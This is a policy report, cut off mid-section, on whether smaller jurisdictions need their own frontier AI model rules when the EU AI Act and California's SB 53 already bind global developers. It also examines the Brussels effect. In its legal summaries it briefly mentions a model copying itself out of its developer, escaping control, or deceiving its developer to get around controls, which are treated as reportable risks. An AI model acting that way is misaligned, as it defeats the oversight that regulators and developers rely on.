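# Whether a smaller jurisdiction needs its own AI model rules when a larger market's rules already bind global developers

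## The laws that already bind the largest AI developers

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence models and sell them worldwide. The European Union and the US state of California have passed laws that require these companies to, among other things, manage severe risks and report serious incidents. Governments elsewhere, such as those of the UK, Australia and South Korea, have to decide whether laws of their own would add anything. Their citizens use the same models, so a local law may only repeat rules that the developers must meet anyway. But if the foreign rules leave local people out in some respect, a local law may be the only way to fill the gap.

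In this report, a *larger market* is a jurisdiction whose rules developers already have to meet, currently mainly the EU and, within the United States, California. A *follower* is a smaller jurisdiction that must choose whether to copy a larger market's rules, recognise them in its own law or simply rely on them. US states can be followers too. New York and Illinois are in roughly the same position relative to California as the United Kingdom, Australia and South Korea are relative to the EU. *Model rules* are legal duties on those who develop or supply AI models. They are separate from rules on the use of AI, which apply to, say, a hospital that runs a diagnostic tool or an employer that uses AI to screen job applications.

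### Frontier developers and the compute thresholds

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so both laws use the amount of computation that went into training as a stand-in. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a very large body of text and other data. Engineers can count the arithmetic operations this takes, usually in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

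The EU has a lower threshold of 10^23 operations and an upper one of 10^25. California's threshold is 10^26, ten times the EU's upper threshold and a thousand times its lower one. California's threshold is also more rigid than the EU's upper one. It determines whether a model is a "frontier model", whereas the EU's creates a presumption that the developer can contest.

Very few organisations can pay for training on this scale. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says that models posing what EU law calls systemic risk come from "a handful of companies", though it adds that this may change. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies whose models the EU rules cover. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the evaluation organisation METR for laboratory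 staff, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that California and EU law govern.

Companies that build on someone else's model mostly fall outside these laws. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. California's law has a similar result because, as Fine points out in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, a company that connects its app to a frontier model has not trained one.

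Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's upper threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite pressure from experts and EU governments. The Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review" on its fact page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The number of companies covered may not rise as much as the number of models, since one developer can release several.

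### The EU's rules on general-purpose models

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for systems in sensitive fields such as policing and employment, and has a separate chapter of rules for general-purpose models. Article 2, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), applies the Act to providers that place these models on the Union market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union".

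A "provider" in this sense is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the model rules interprets "placing on the market" broadly to include access through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model), downloads, cloud services and integration into an application. It can also include a model used only inside the company, if the process it is used in is essential to a product for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. A developer in San Francisco that opens its API to customers in Lisbon is therefore a provider under the Act. A developer that keeps a model off the Union market altogether has no obligations for that model under these rules.

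Providers from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before they start selling. Some developers of open-source models escape this duty.

The lower of the two tiers covers every *general-purpose AI model*, which the Act defines as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This is a low threshold, corresponding, according to the Commission, to a model with a billion parameters and a large training dataset. A model above the threshold may still fall outside the tier if its abilities are narrow, and a versatile model may fall inside despite being below it. The threshold comes from guidelines that do not bind the courts, and only the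 Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text. The Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover them.

For this tier the duties are mostly about paperwork. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the current text of that provision, a provider must:

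- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content on which it trained the model.

Developers who release a model under a free and open licence and publish its parameters are exempt from the first two requirements, unless the model is classed as having systemic risk.

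The Act uses the term *systemic risk*, which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can be classified as posing this risk. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. The second is by designation. The Commission can designate a model below this threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The same article says the Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, which it can do by a delegated act, without a new law.

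A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. In the notice, the provider may argue that the model is less capable than its computation suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply from then on. If it disagrees, they apply from when the model met the threshold. Notification can come during training, so the Commission may learn of a model before it reaches the market, even though the Act otherwise doesn't cover research and testing before that point.

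Article 55 adds four duties, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reprints in part and the Commission's FAQ summarises. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. It must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission and legally the same body.

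The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An incident can qualify even if its link to an AI system is indirect.

### The code of practice

Duties as general as "assess and mitigate" give developers little guidance on how to comply. A code of practice drafted by independent experts supplies the detail. Signing it is voluntary, and the Commission and the member states have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

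Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it meets the same duties, for example with an analysis of the gaps between its own measures and the code's. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises an interview in which Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, called the code a "checklist" and said the Commission would have to put more questions to companies that chose another route.

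Under the safety chapter, signatories should manage four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. They should bring in independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. Evaluators may also get a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed, where the assessment calls for it and security allows. Each signatory must define a security goal that names the kinds of attacker it intends to keep away from its models, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. Insider threats include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company.

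The code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". According to Kodama and Chen, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of a model's parameters), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution.

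### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Providers have had to meet the model rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

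The European Commission's *Article 101* puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company that takes in €20 billion a year could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, withholds information or supplies misleading information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access to its model. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise the fine. The Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. The 7 percent figure often cited in news coverage of the Act applies to its bans on certain AI practices, not to the model rules.

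The Commission presents fines as a fallback. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes technical talks with the developers as its "first tool of choice" and expects them to continue as before or intensify.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The recitals link the changes to problems in another part of the Act, where technical standards for high-risk systems were late and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still contains the 10^25 presumption and the 3 percent ceiling.

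### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first US state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

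California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is short and much narrower than the EU Act. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The definitions do not require the developer to have an office or customers in California. This matters little for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, which are all headquartered there.

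SB 53 deals only with *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The list does not include harmful manipulation, which the EU code covers.

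The statute's central duty requires large frontier developers to write and publish a "frontier AI framework", more commonly known as a *safety framework*. It must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the capability levels at which a model would become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model parameters and the risks of using a model inside the company. The statute leaves the substance to the developer, so it sets no minimum level of safety. But a company that fails to follow its own published framework breaks the law. The company may change the framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

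Every frontier developer must also publish a report on basic matters such as intended uses and restrictions when it releases a new model. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks of models they use internally, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger or a violation to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or their superiors.

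Incident reports are due from all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. The statute recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk.

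The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to inform the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be any law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction".

Under California's SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. The Act gives no California body the power to demand access to a model or to take one off the market. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of the state's own, and the Act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

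### The two laws side by side

The table compares SB 53 with the upper tier of the EU rules, since that is the part that covers the same companies.

| | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law binds | Any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters; the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
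| What they must do | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, summarise the risks of internal use, report critical safety incidents |
| Time limit for incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
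| Who receives the information | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities in the EU; the public gets a summary of training content | The public, for frameworks and model reports; the Office of Emergency Services, for incidents and internal-use summaries; an appropriate authority with jurisdiction, for 24-hour disclosures |
| Who can punish | The European Commission: fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The California Attorney General, through a civil action: up to $1 million per violation |

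A company under both laws can owe different reports for the same event. If hackers steal a model's parameters and nobody is physically harmed as a result, the developer has five days to report the theft under the EU code, but the theft alone does not qualify as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. SB 53 does require developers to report certain kinds of deception by a model, even if no one has been harmed.

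In the EU, developers send incident reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to the authorities of the member states, and the Commission decides on fines. In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services. That office and the Attorney General may share the reports with the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the Governor an annual anonymized summary of the incidents.

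## Why a developer may apply one market's rules everywhere

Companies often follow EU rules even in countries with laxer laws, because one way of working can be cheaper than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect* in a 2012 paper and set out the theory at length in a 2020 book. The EU AI Act does not require a developer to give its customers in Australia the same protection as its customers in France, but if the effect works for frontier models, people in a follower country get some of the benefit of EU law without their own parliament acting. This is why some people in the UK cite the effect as an argument against a separate law.

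The Brussels effect is *de facto* when companies choose to apply EU rules outside the EU, and *de jure* when other countries pass laws modelled on the EU's. A Californian developer's compliance in Spain is not evidence of either, because the EU AI Act already applies to it there. For a smaller jurisdiction, the relevant evidence is whether the developer also applies those rules to customers outside the EU, such as those in Seoul.

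### Bradford's five conditions applied to frontier models

In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025), Almada lists the conditions under which Bradford's theory predicts that EU rules will spread:

- *Market size*: companies want to sell in the EU badly enough to accept its rules.
- *Regulatory capacity*: the EU can design workable rules and impose them.
- *Strict rules*: a company that meets the EU's requirements will probably meet those of other countries too.
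- *A target that cannot easily move away*: regulation does not greatly reduce demand or drive the business elsewhere.
- *A product that is costly to split*: selling one version in the EU and another outside it is impractical or expensive.

The EU market is large enough to keep frontier developers in it. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, put its share of worldwide AI spending at 5 to 20 percent. They argue that a market's absolute size affects whether a company stays and complies, while its relative size affects whether the company then applies the EU's rules elsewhere. The EU looks weaker on relative size. A company with most of its customers outside the EU has a lot to lose if the compliant version sells less well to them.

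So far, developers have mostly stayed in the EU market. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, found that 11 percent reached the EU later than the US or not at all. In the first five months of 2026, the developers did not delay or withhold any publicly released model. The small number of developers also makes it easier to apply one market's rules everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that companies in a concentrated market can adopt a strict standard together, so that none falls behind its rivals. Their example is the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which Google and Facebook applied worldwide.

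Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. Almada notes that the AI Office has hired legal and technical experts. But capacity also includes enforcement, because companies that can ignore a rule inside the EU have no reason to adopt a practice they could then extend to other countries. The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026, so whether the EU meets this condition still depends on what developers expect the Commission to do.

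The EU's rules are strict by international standards. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) counted the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk among the parts of the Act that went further than the law elsewhere. California has since passed SB 53, but it is milder than the Act. Siegmann and Anderljung's version of the condition requires only that the EU be stricter on some points.

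The EU's rules are also fairly hard to avoid. Consumers will not leave the EU to get better AI products. Some businesses could move operations abroad, but Siegmann and Anderljung expect this to be worthwhile only if compliance is very expensive. Developers cannot escape the Act by moving their headquarters, since it applies to whoever supplies the EU market. Almada and Radu add that a developer has little control over whether its model gets the systemic-risk label. By contrast, a company that sells a system on the Act's high-risk list can sometimes avoid the rules by declaring that its system is not high-risk.

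The last condition holds only in part. Training a frontier model is so expensive that hardly any developer would train a second one to satisfy one regulator. Almada and Radu think that even large providers might find a separate EU version of their technical infrastructure too costly to maintain. The product around the model is easier to vary by market. Tesla complied with a 2018 revision of EU driver-assistance rules by restricting Autopilot in Europe through a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Frontier developers can do much the same. GovAI found that Anthropic made its model Claude 3 Opus available through the API in the EU and the US at the same time, but released the web app, which used the same model, 71 days later in the EU.

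### The developer's choice between two costs

Siegmann and Anderljung break the developer's decision into two steps. First it decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the EU-compliant product elsewhere too or to keep a separate version for other markets. Their condition for choosing a single version comes down to this inequality:

*L + V < F + D*

The left side is the cost of applying the EU rule everywhere. Outside the EU, *L* is the revenue the company loses because customers like the compliant version less, and *V* is the added running cost of compliance, such as more staff to monitor the product. The right side is the cost of keeping two versions. *F* is the fixed cost of complying separately with other countries' laws, and *D* is the cost of building and maintaining the second version. The initial cost of meeting the EU rule is on neither side because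 the company has already paid it to stay in the EU market.

*L* can be negative, since a company may earn more abroad by complying. Siegmann and Anderljung mention that buyers in Australia and New Zealand see a sign of quality in the EU's CE mark, which manufacturers put on products that meet EU safety rules. A company may also fear being accused of a double standard. Nestlé, for example, was criticized for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries.

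Suppose an EU rule requires a developer to make its model refuse more questions about dangerous biology, and some researchers outside the EU cancel their subscriptions because they find the stricter model less useful. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Invented figures, € million a year | The developer must change the training | A filter on the finished model is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost outside the EU (*L*) | 20 | 20 |
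| Extra running costs outside the EU (*V*) | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost of applying the rule everywhere | 30 | 30 |
| Separate compliance with other countries' laws (*F*) | 5 | 5 |
| Building and maintaining a second version (*D*) | 115 | 3 |
| Total cost of keeping two versions | 120 | 8 |
| Cheaper choice | One version everywhere | Filter for EU users only |

The rule and the customers are the same in both columns, but the developer offers two versions only in the second, where a filter makes the extra version cheap. In the first column, it would be worth training two models if the loss of revenue outside the EU rose above €110 million.

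Siegmann and Anderljung call a split at the training stage "early forking". They consider it one of the main things that make a de facto effect likely, because a company that splits its product this early loses economies of scale. A late split requires little more than a way to tell where the user is, and they expect that checking the IP address or app store will generally be enough. Companies that already sell different versions in different markets are also more likely to keep doing so.

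In the model, a product that complies with EU law is assumed to comply with every other country's law too. If a country passes a rule that conflicts with the EU's, the developer needs a separate version for that country anyway and no longer has a reason to extend the EU standard there. A small country without such a rule hardly affects the developer's decision, because sales there would rarely pay for a separate version. Its residents therefore probably get whatever the developer sells in larger markets outside the EU.

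### Which duties benefit people elsewhere

The same law can contain duties of both kinds. The table sorts the main duties in the EU Act and SB 53 by what they do for people in a country without model rules. A model's "weights" are its parameters, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

| Duty | Effect in a country without model rules |
|---|---|
| Safety work during training | Reaches every user of the same model |
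| Securing the weights against theft | Protects everyone, since a thief could use stolen weights anywhere |
| Evaluating the model and assessing its risks | The test results apply wherever the same model is on sale, but the EU duty covers only risks "at Union level" |
| Publishing safety frameworks, model reports and summaries of training content | Anyone can read them |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | The developer can cheaply offer the same documents to customers elsewhere, but need not |
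| Conditions on release, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model | None directly; the developer can keep selling the model elsewhere |
| User rights and product features | Can differ by country |
| Notifications and incident reports | Go only to the authorities the law names |

How much of the safety work reaches other countries depends on how the developer does it, which the Act leaves largely open. A developer could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, so that users in Sydney get the same refusals as users in Paris. It could also filter requests and responses only for EU accounts. Siegmann and Anderljung wrote that how far developers can change a finished model, with filters or with further training on a small amount of data, is largely an empirical question. The Brussels effect is weaker if these methods work well.

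For some severe risks, an EU-only filter would make little sense. A terrorist who gets help with a biological weapon from an unfiltered account outside the EU can still attack a European city. A developer that takes its duty to mitigate risks to the EU seriously has a reason to apply such safeguards everywhere, even if running separate versions would be cheap. This reasoning does not apply to harms that stay where the user is, such as a chatbot's bad advice to a teenager in Melbourne.

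If tests for the EU market reveal a dangerous flaw, a developer will find it hard to leave the flaw in place elsewhere, especially, as Siegmann and Anderljung note, if a US court might later ask what it knew. They also mention that a company worried about this kind of liability might instead separate its EU product from its others, so that findings about one do not obviously apply to the rest. For frontier models that would be expensive, because the company would probably have to maintain models different enough that the findings do not carry over.

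Companies sometimes extend EU rights to users elsewhere, even when they could easily limit those rights to the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 thesis on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which found that 58 percent of popular websites offered US users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it with them. A government that relies on this practice cannot know in advance which companies will follow it, and those that do can stop at any time.

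Reports to the authorities do not extend to other countries in this way. A developer that reports an incident to the AI Office has met its EU reporting duty, even if no one in the country where the incident happened is told.

### What scholars expected

In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung forecast the effects of the Commission's April 2021 draft, which contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. They tentatively expected parts of the law to have a de facto effect abroad, most of all for high-risk systems that large US technology companies sell worldwide, such as software for managing workers. They thought this less likely for government uses and credit scoring, where suppliers already work country by country. They considered the duties on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the most likely to spread.

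They were less sure about "foundation models", the large models on which others build products. They wrote that the outcome would depend partly on whether lawmakers extended the Act to these models, and on whether compliance required changes as early as training. Lawmakers did extend it. Whether compliance affects training is still up to each developer, so the forecast for frontier models remains open even though the Act is in force.

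In the same year, Alex Engler argued in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that the Brussels effect would be limited. He noted that EU lawmakers were citing it as a reason to pass the Act quickly. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, he expected online platforms such as LinkedIn, whose algorithms place job advertisements and recommend candidates, to avoid splitting their systems by region. They say he expected companies whose products already differed by region to keep adapting them.

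The two analyses are closer than their conclusions suggest, because in both, the outcome depends on how deeply a company must change its product to comply. They differ on the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, which Engler thought more likely to spread. Siegmann and Anderljung replied that a website can show such a notice only to European visitors, so it would spread only if customers elsewhere came to value it.

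Almada and Radu accept that the Act will have a limited Brussels effect but think that effect could do harm. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so the drafters based the Act on its power over the internal market and borrowed the methods of product safety law. Those methods treat risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, which works for an exploding boiler but much less well for harm to people's rights that cannot be quantified or that builds up from many small acts. If companies and the public elsewhere take compliance with EU law as proof that a system is trustworthy, the harms the Act handles badly will get less attention than before. Legislatures that lack technical expertise may also copy the Act with its weaknesses, though Almada and Radu consider this less likely.

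This objection is strongest for systems that make decisions about welfare or jobs. The rules on frontier models deal largely with severe, large-scale harms, which are more naturally measured by probability and severity. But a similar problem can arise with frontier models, because a government told that a model complies with EU law may assume that the developer has assessed the risks to that country's population, which the Act does not require.

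### What companies and governments have done

The broadest evidence on companies comes from the AI Company Data Initiative, a survey of how companies govern AI that covers 11 sectors and six regions. The Thomson Reuters Foundation built it with UNESCO, according to the foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026). *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports the foundation's finding that 13 percent of 2,973 companies had a formal AI governance framework. Of those with a framework, 53 percent referred to the Act, and 47 percent of the companies that referred to it were headquartered outside the EU.

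These percentages work out to about 390 companies with a framework. Of those, about 205 cite the Act, including about 96 outside the EU, or roughly 3 percent of the sample. The foundation describes the effect as visible and significant but "not yet broad-based".

Hajdari explains that the Act applies to any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU, so companies based elsewhere can be bound by it, even though Hajdari also writes that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow it. US companies make up 35 percent of the non-EU group, and Hajdari attributes North America's lead largely to technology and healthcare firms with a significant presence in the EU market. Many of these firms probably cite the Act because it binds them. The figures do not distinguish them from companies that follow the Act voluntarily, and only voluntary compliance would be evidence of a Brussels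 effect.

A company can also cite the Act in a policy document, which investors may well read, without complying with it or changing anything for its customers. In the same survey, only 12.4 percent of companies had a policy requiring a human to review individual AI decisions. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, welcomes the findings but argues that the real test is whether people can challenge harmful outcomes. Since the sample spans 11 sectors, most of the companies in it use AI rather than train frontier models, so the survey provides little evidence either way about model rules.

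GovAI's data is more directly relevant because it covers how four of the largest developers respond when a law obstructs a release. GovAI found 68 cases in which a company delayed or withheld a release in the EU or the UK, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text products. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and about 15 percent in the UK. For the products they delayed or withheld, the companies chose to treat Europe differently rather than apply its rules everywhere.

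The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays. It had little chance of finding such evidence, because the rules on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data and the Commission could not yet enforce them. GovAI did not put the study through formal peer review, and the researchers had to infer the companies' reasons from public sources.

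The EU and the UK have broadly the same data protection law, but delays are less common in the UK, at 7 percent against 11. GovAI attributes this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. Arnal makes a similar point about Meta in *AI at Risk in the EU*: the UK quickly decided that the company could train its generative model on its users' data, while the EU's more complex system of regulators produced contradictory interpretations. Developers evidently respond to how authorities apply a law as well as to its text, so a country that copies the EU's wording will not necessarily get the same behaviour from them.

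De jure spread, in which other governments adopt similar laws, has been modest. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways it can happen. A government may copy EU law because it thinks the law is well designed. The EU may promote its approach in negotiations and international standards bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby at home for similar rules, so that local competitors bear the same costs. The EU may also make trade or other benefits depend on equivalent laws. Siegmann and Anderljung considered the first route plausible for smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU, but thought the AI Act was much less likely to influence US federal law.

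Anda Bologa, in an undated article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), found that few countries had modeled their laws on the EU's AI Act. Peru had passed two AI laws that resembled it, and Canada and Brazil were still drafting similar frameworks. Norway was incorporating the Act into its own law, while Switzerland had decided not to copy it and planned targeted changes to existing laws. The UK, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches. The article dates from early in Donald Trump's second term as US president, so some of these details may have changed.

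South Korea shows why it is difficult to count copies of the EU's rules. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, uses the EU's language of risk and transparency, but Bologa points out that it omits the EU's demanding pre-launch checks and caps fines at 30 million won (about €21,000). Some people describe the Korean law as influenced by the EU, but Almada doubts that this is right. Brazil's bill is a clearer case of imitation, but the part it borrows, in Bologa's account, is the EU's classification of AI systems by risk. The EU's duties on frontier developers are in a separate chapter, and none of her examples copies that chapter.

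The slow uptake has several compatible explanations. Bologa cites the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who considers the Act too complex to serve as a template, and adds that it imposes high costs before a product launches. Almada expects that many countries lack the expertise to run such a system, and that some will avoid following the EU for reasons of sovereignty. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) concludes that the effect is less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* questions whether Bradford's theory fits the Act at all. It describes the Act as largely procedural and open-ended, which would suit regulators learning from one another better than the EU exporting a finished standard.

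None of this refutes the de facto effect, which doesn't require other countries to pass laws. A strong de facto effect might reduce copying, since a government whose residents already benefit from EU rules has less to gain from enacting them. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the opposite, because a law is easier to introduce once companies comply with it, and those companies may lobby for it. They acknowledged, however, that researchers had shown compliance leading to copying for only one piece of EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management and auditing.

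## The argument that a follower can do without its own law

A few weeks after Labour won the UK's 2024 general election with a promise to regulate powerful AI models, Meyers (2024), in *In the UK's plans for AI, Brussels still looms large*, questioned whether the UK needed such rules at all. Meyers, then assistant director of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, started from the Brussels effect. His argument has four steps:

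1. Developers of the most advanced models have to meet the EU's model rules in order to sell there.
2. They may well meet those rules worldwide. They want their models to be used as widely as possible, partly because many models improve with user feedback, so they have little reason to create a separate version for the EU.
3. If they comply worldwide, people in the UK get the protection of the EU rules anyway, and it is unclear that UK rules are necessary.
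4. If they comply worldwide, the UK also suffers any damage the EU rules do to innovation, so adopting similar rules would do little further harm.

Worldwide compliance therefore makes a copy of the EU rules both less useful and less harmful. This lowers the stakes of legislating but doesn't settle whether to do it. That depends on the benefits and drawbacks that remain even if every developer follows EU rules everywhere. For example, the UK would have to pay people to run its law, but it might receive incident reports that would otherwise go only to Brussels.

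The argument also applies only when the smaller jurisdiction copies the larger market's rules. If the UK passed a rule that the EU does not have, developers would not already be following it, so both its benefits and its costs would be new.

Meyers thought the aims of regulating the most powerful models were sound and that voluntary standards had proved insufficient, since several developers had not kept their commitments to the previous government, so he did not conclude that the UK should do without a law. He advised the UK to cover only a handful of models, keep its rules compatible with the EU's and leave companies that merely use AI to existing law. He also wanted developers to test their own models under government supervision, as in the EU, because they probably understand the risks better than a public regulator. At the time, the UK government's AI Safety Institute was testing models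 itself.

### A formula for the added value

A simple formula helps to separate the parts of the argument. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities in it:

*added value = (1 − r) × H × e + N − C*

Here *r* is the share of the protection people in the follower get anyway, because developers apply the larger market's rules everywhere. *H* is the harm the rule would prevent if developers applied it fully, and *e* is the chance that developers obey the local version. *N* is the value of the incident notices, enforcement and influence that the local law brings. *C* is the added cost to developers and the government.

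Suppose that 90 percent of the protection would arrive without a local law (*r* = 0.9), a fully applied rule would avoid harm worth 100 units a year (*H* = 100), and developers have an 80 percent chance of obeying the local rule (*e* = 0.8). The first term is then 0.1 × 100 × 0.8 = 8 units a year. If none of the protection would arrive without a local law, the law would be worth 80 units a year before costs.

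The cost also falls in Meyers's argument. Suppose meeting the rule from scratch would cost 50 units a year, and developers' worldwide compliance already covers a share *r* of that. Suppose also that a separate local regime, with its own staff and paperwork, costs another 4 units whatever developers do elsewhere. *C* is then (1 − r) × 50 + 4. The table shows the result for three values of *r* and two values of *N*, all invented.

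| Share of protection that arrives anyway (*r*) | Extra protection from the local law | Added cost (*C*) | Added value if *N* = 2 | Added value if *N* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 29 | 13 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 4.5 | −1.7 | 2.3 |

If the larger market's rules already provide half of the protection, a local law is worth having at either value of *N*. If they provide 99 percent, the law is worth having only if notice, enforcement and influence are worth more than it costs to run. So the more a government trusts the Brussels effect, the more its decision should depend on *N* and the cost of administration.

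A single figure for *r* hides large differences between duties. *r* is close to 1 for securing a model's parameters against theft, but zero for a filter that covers only EU accounts. A follower could therefore legislate only on the duties that don't already protect its residents.

### Scarce staff and little bargaining power

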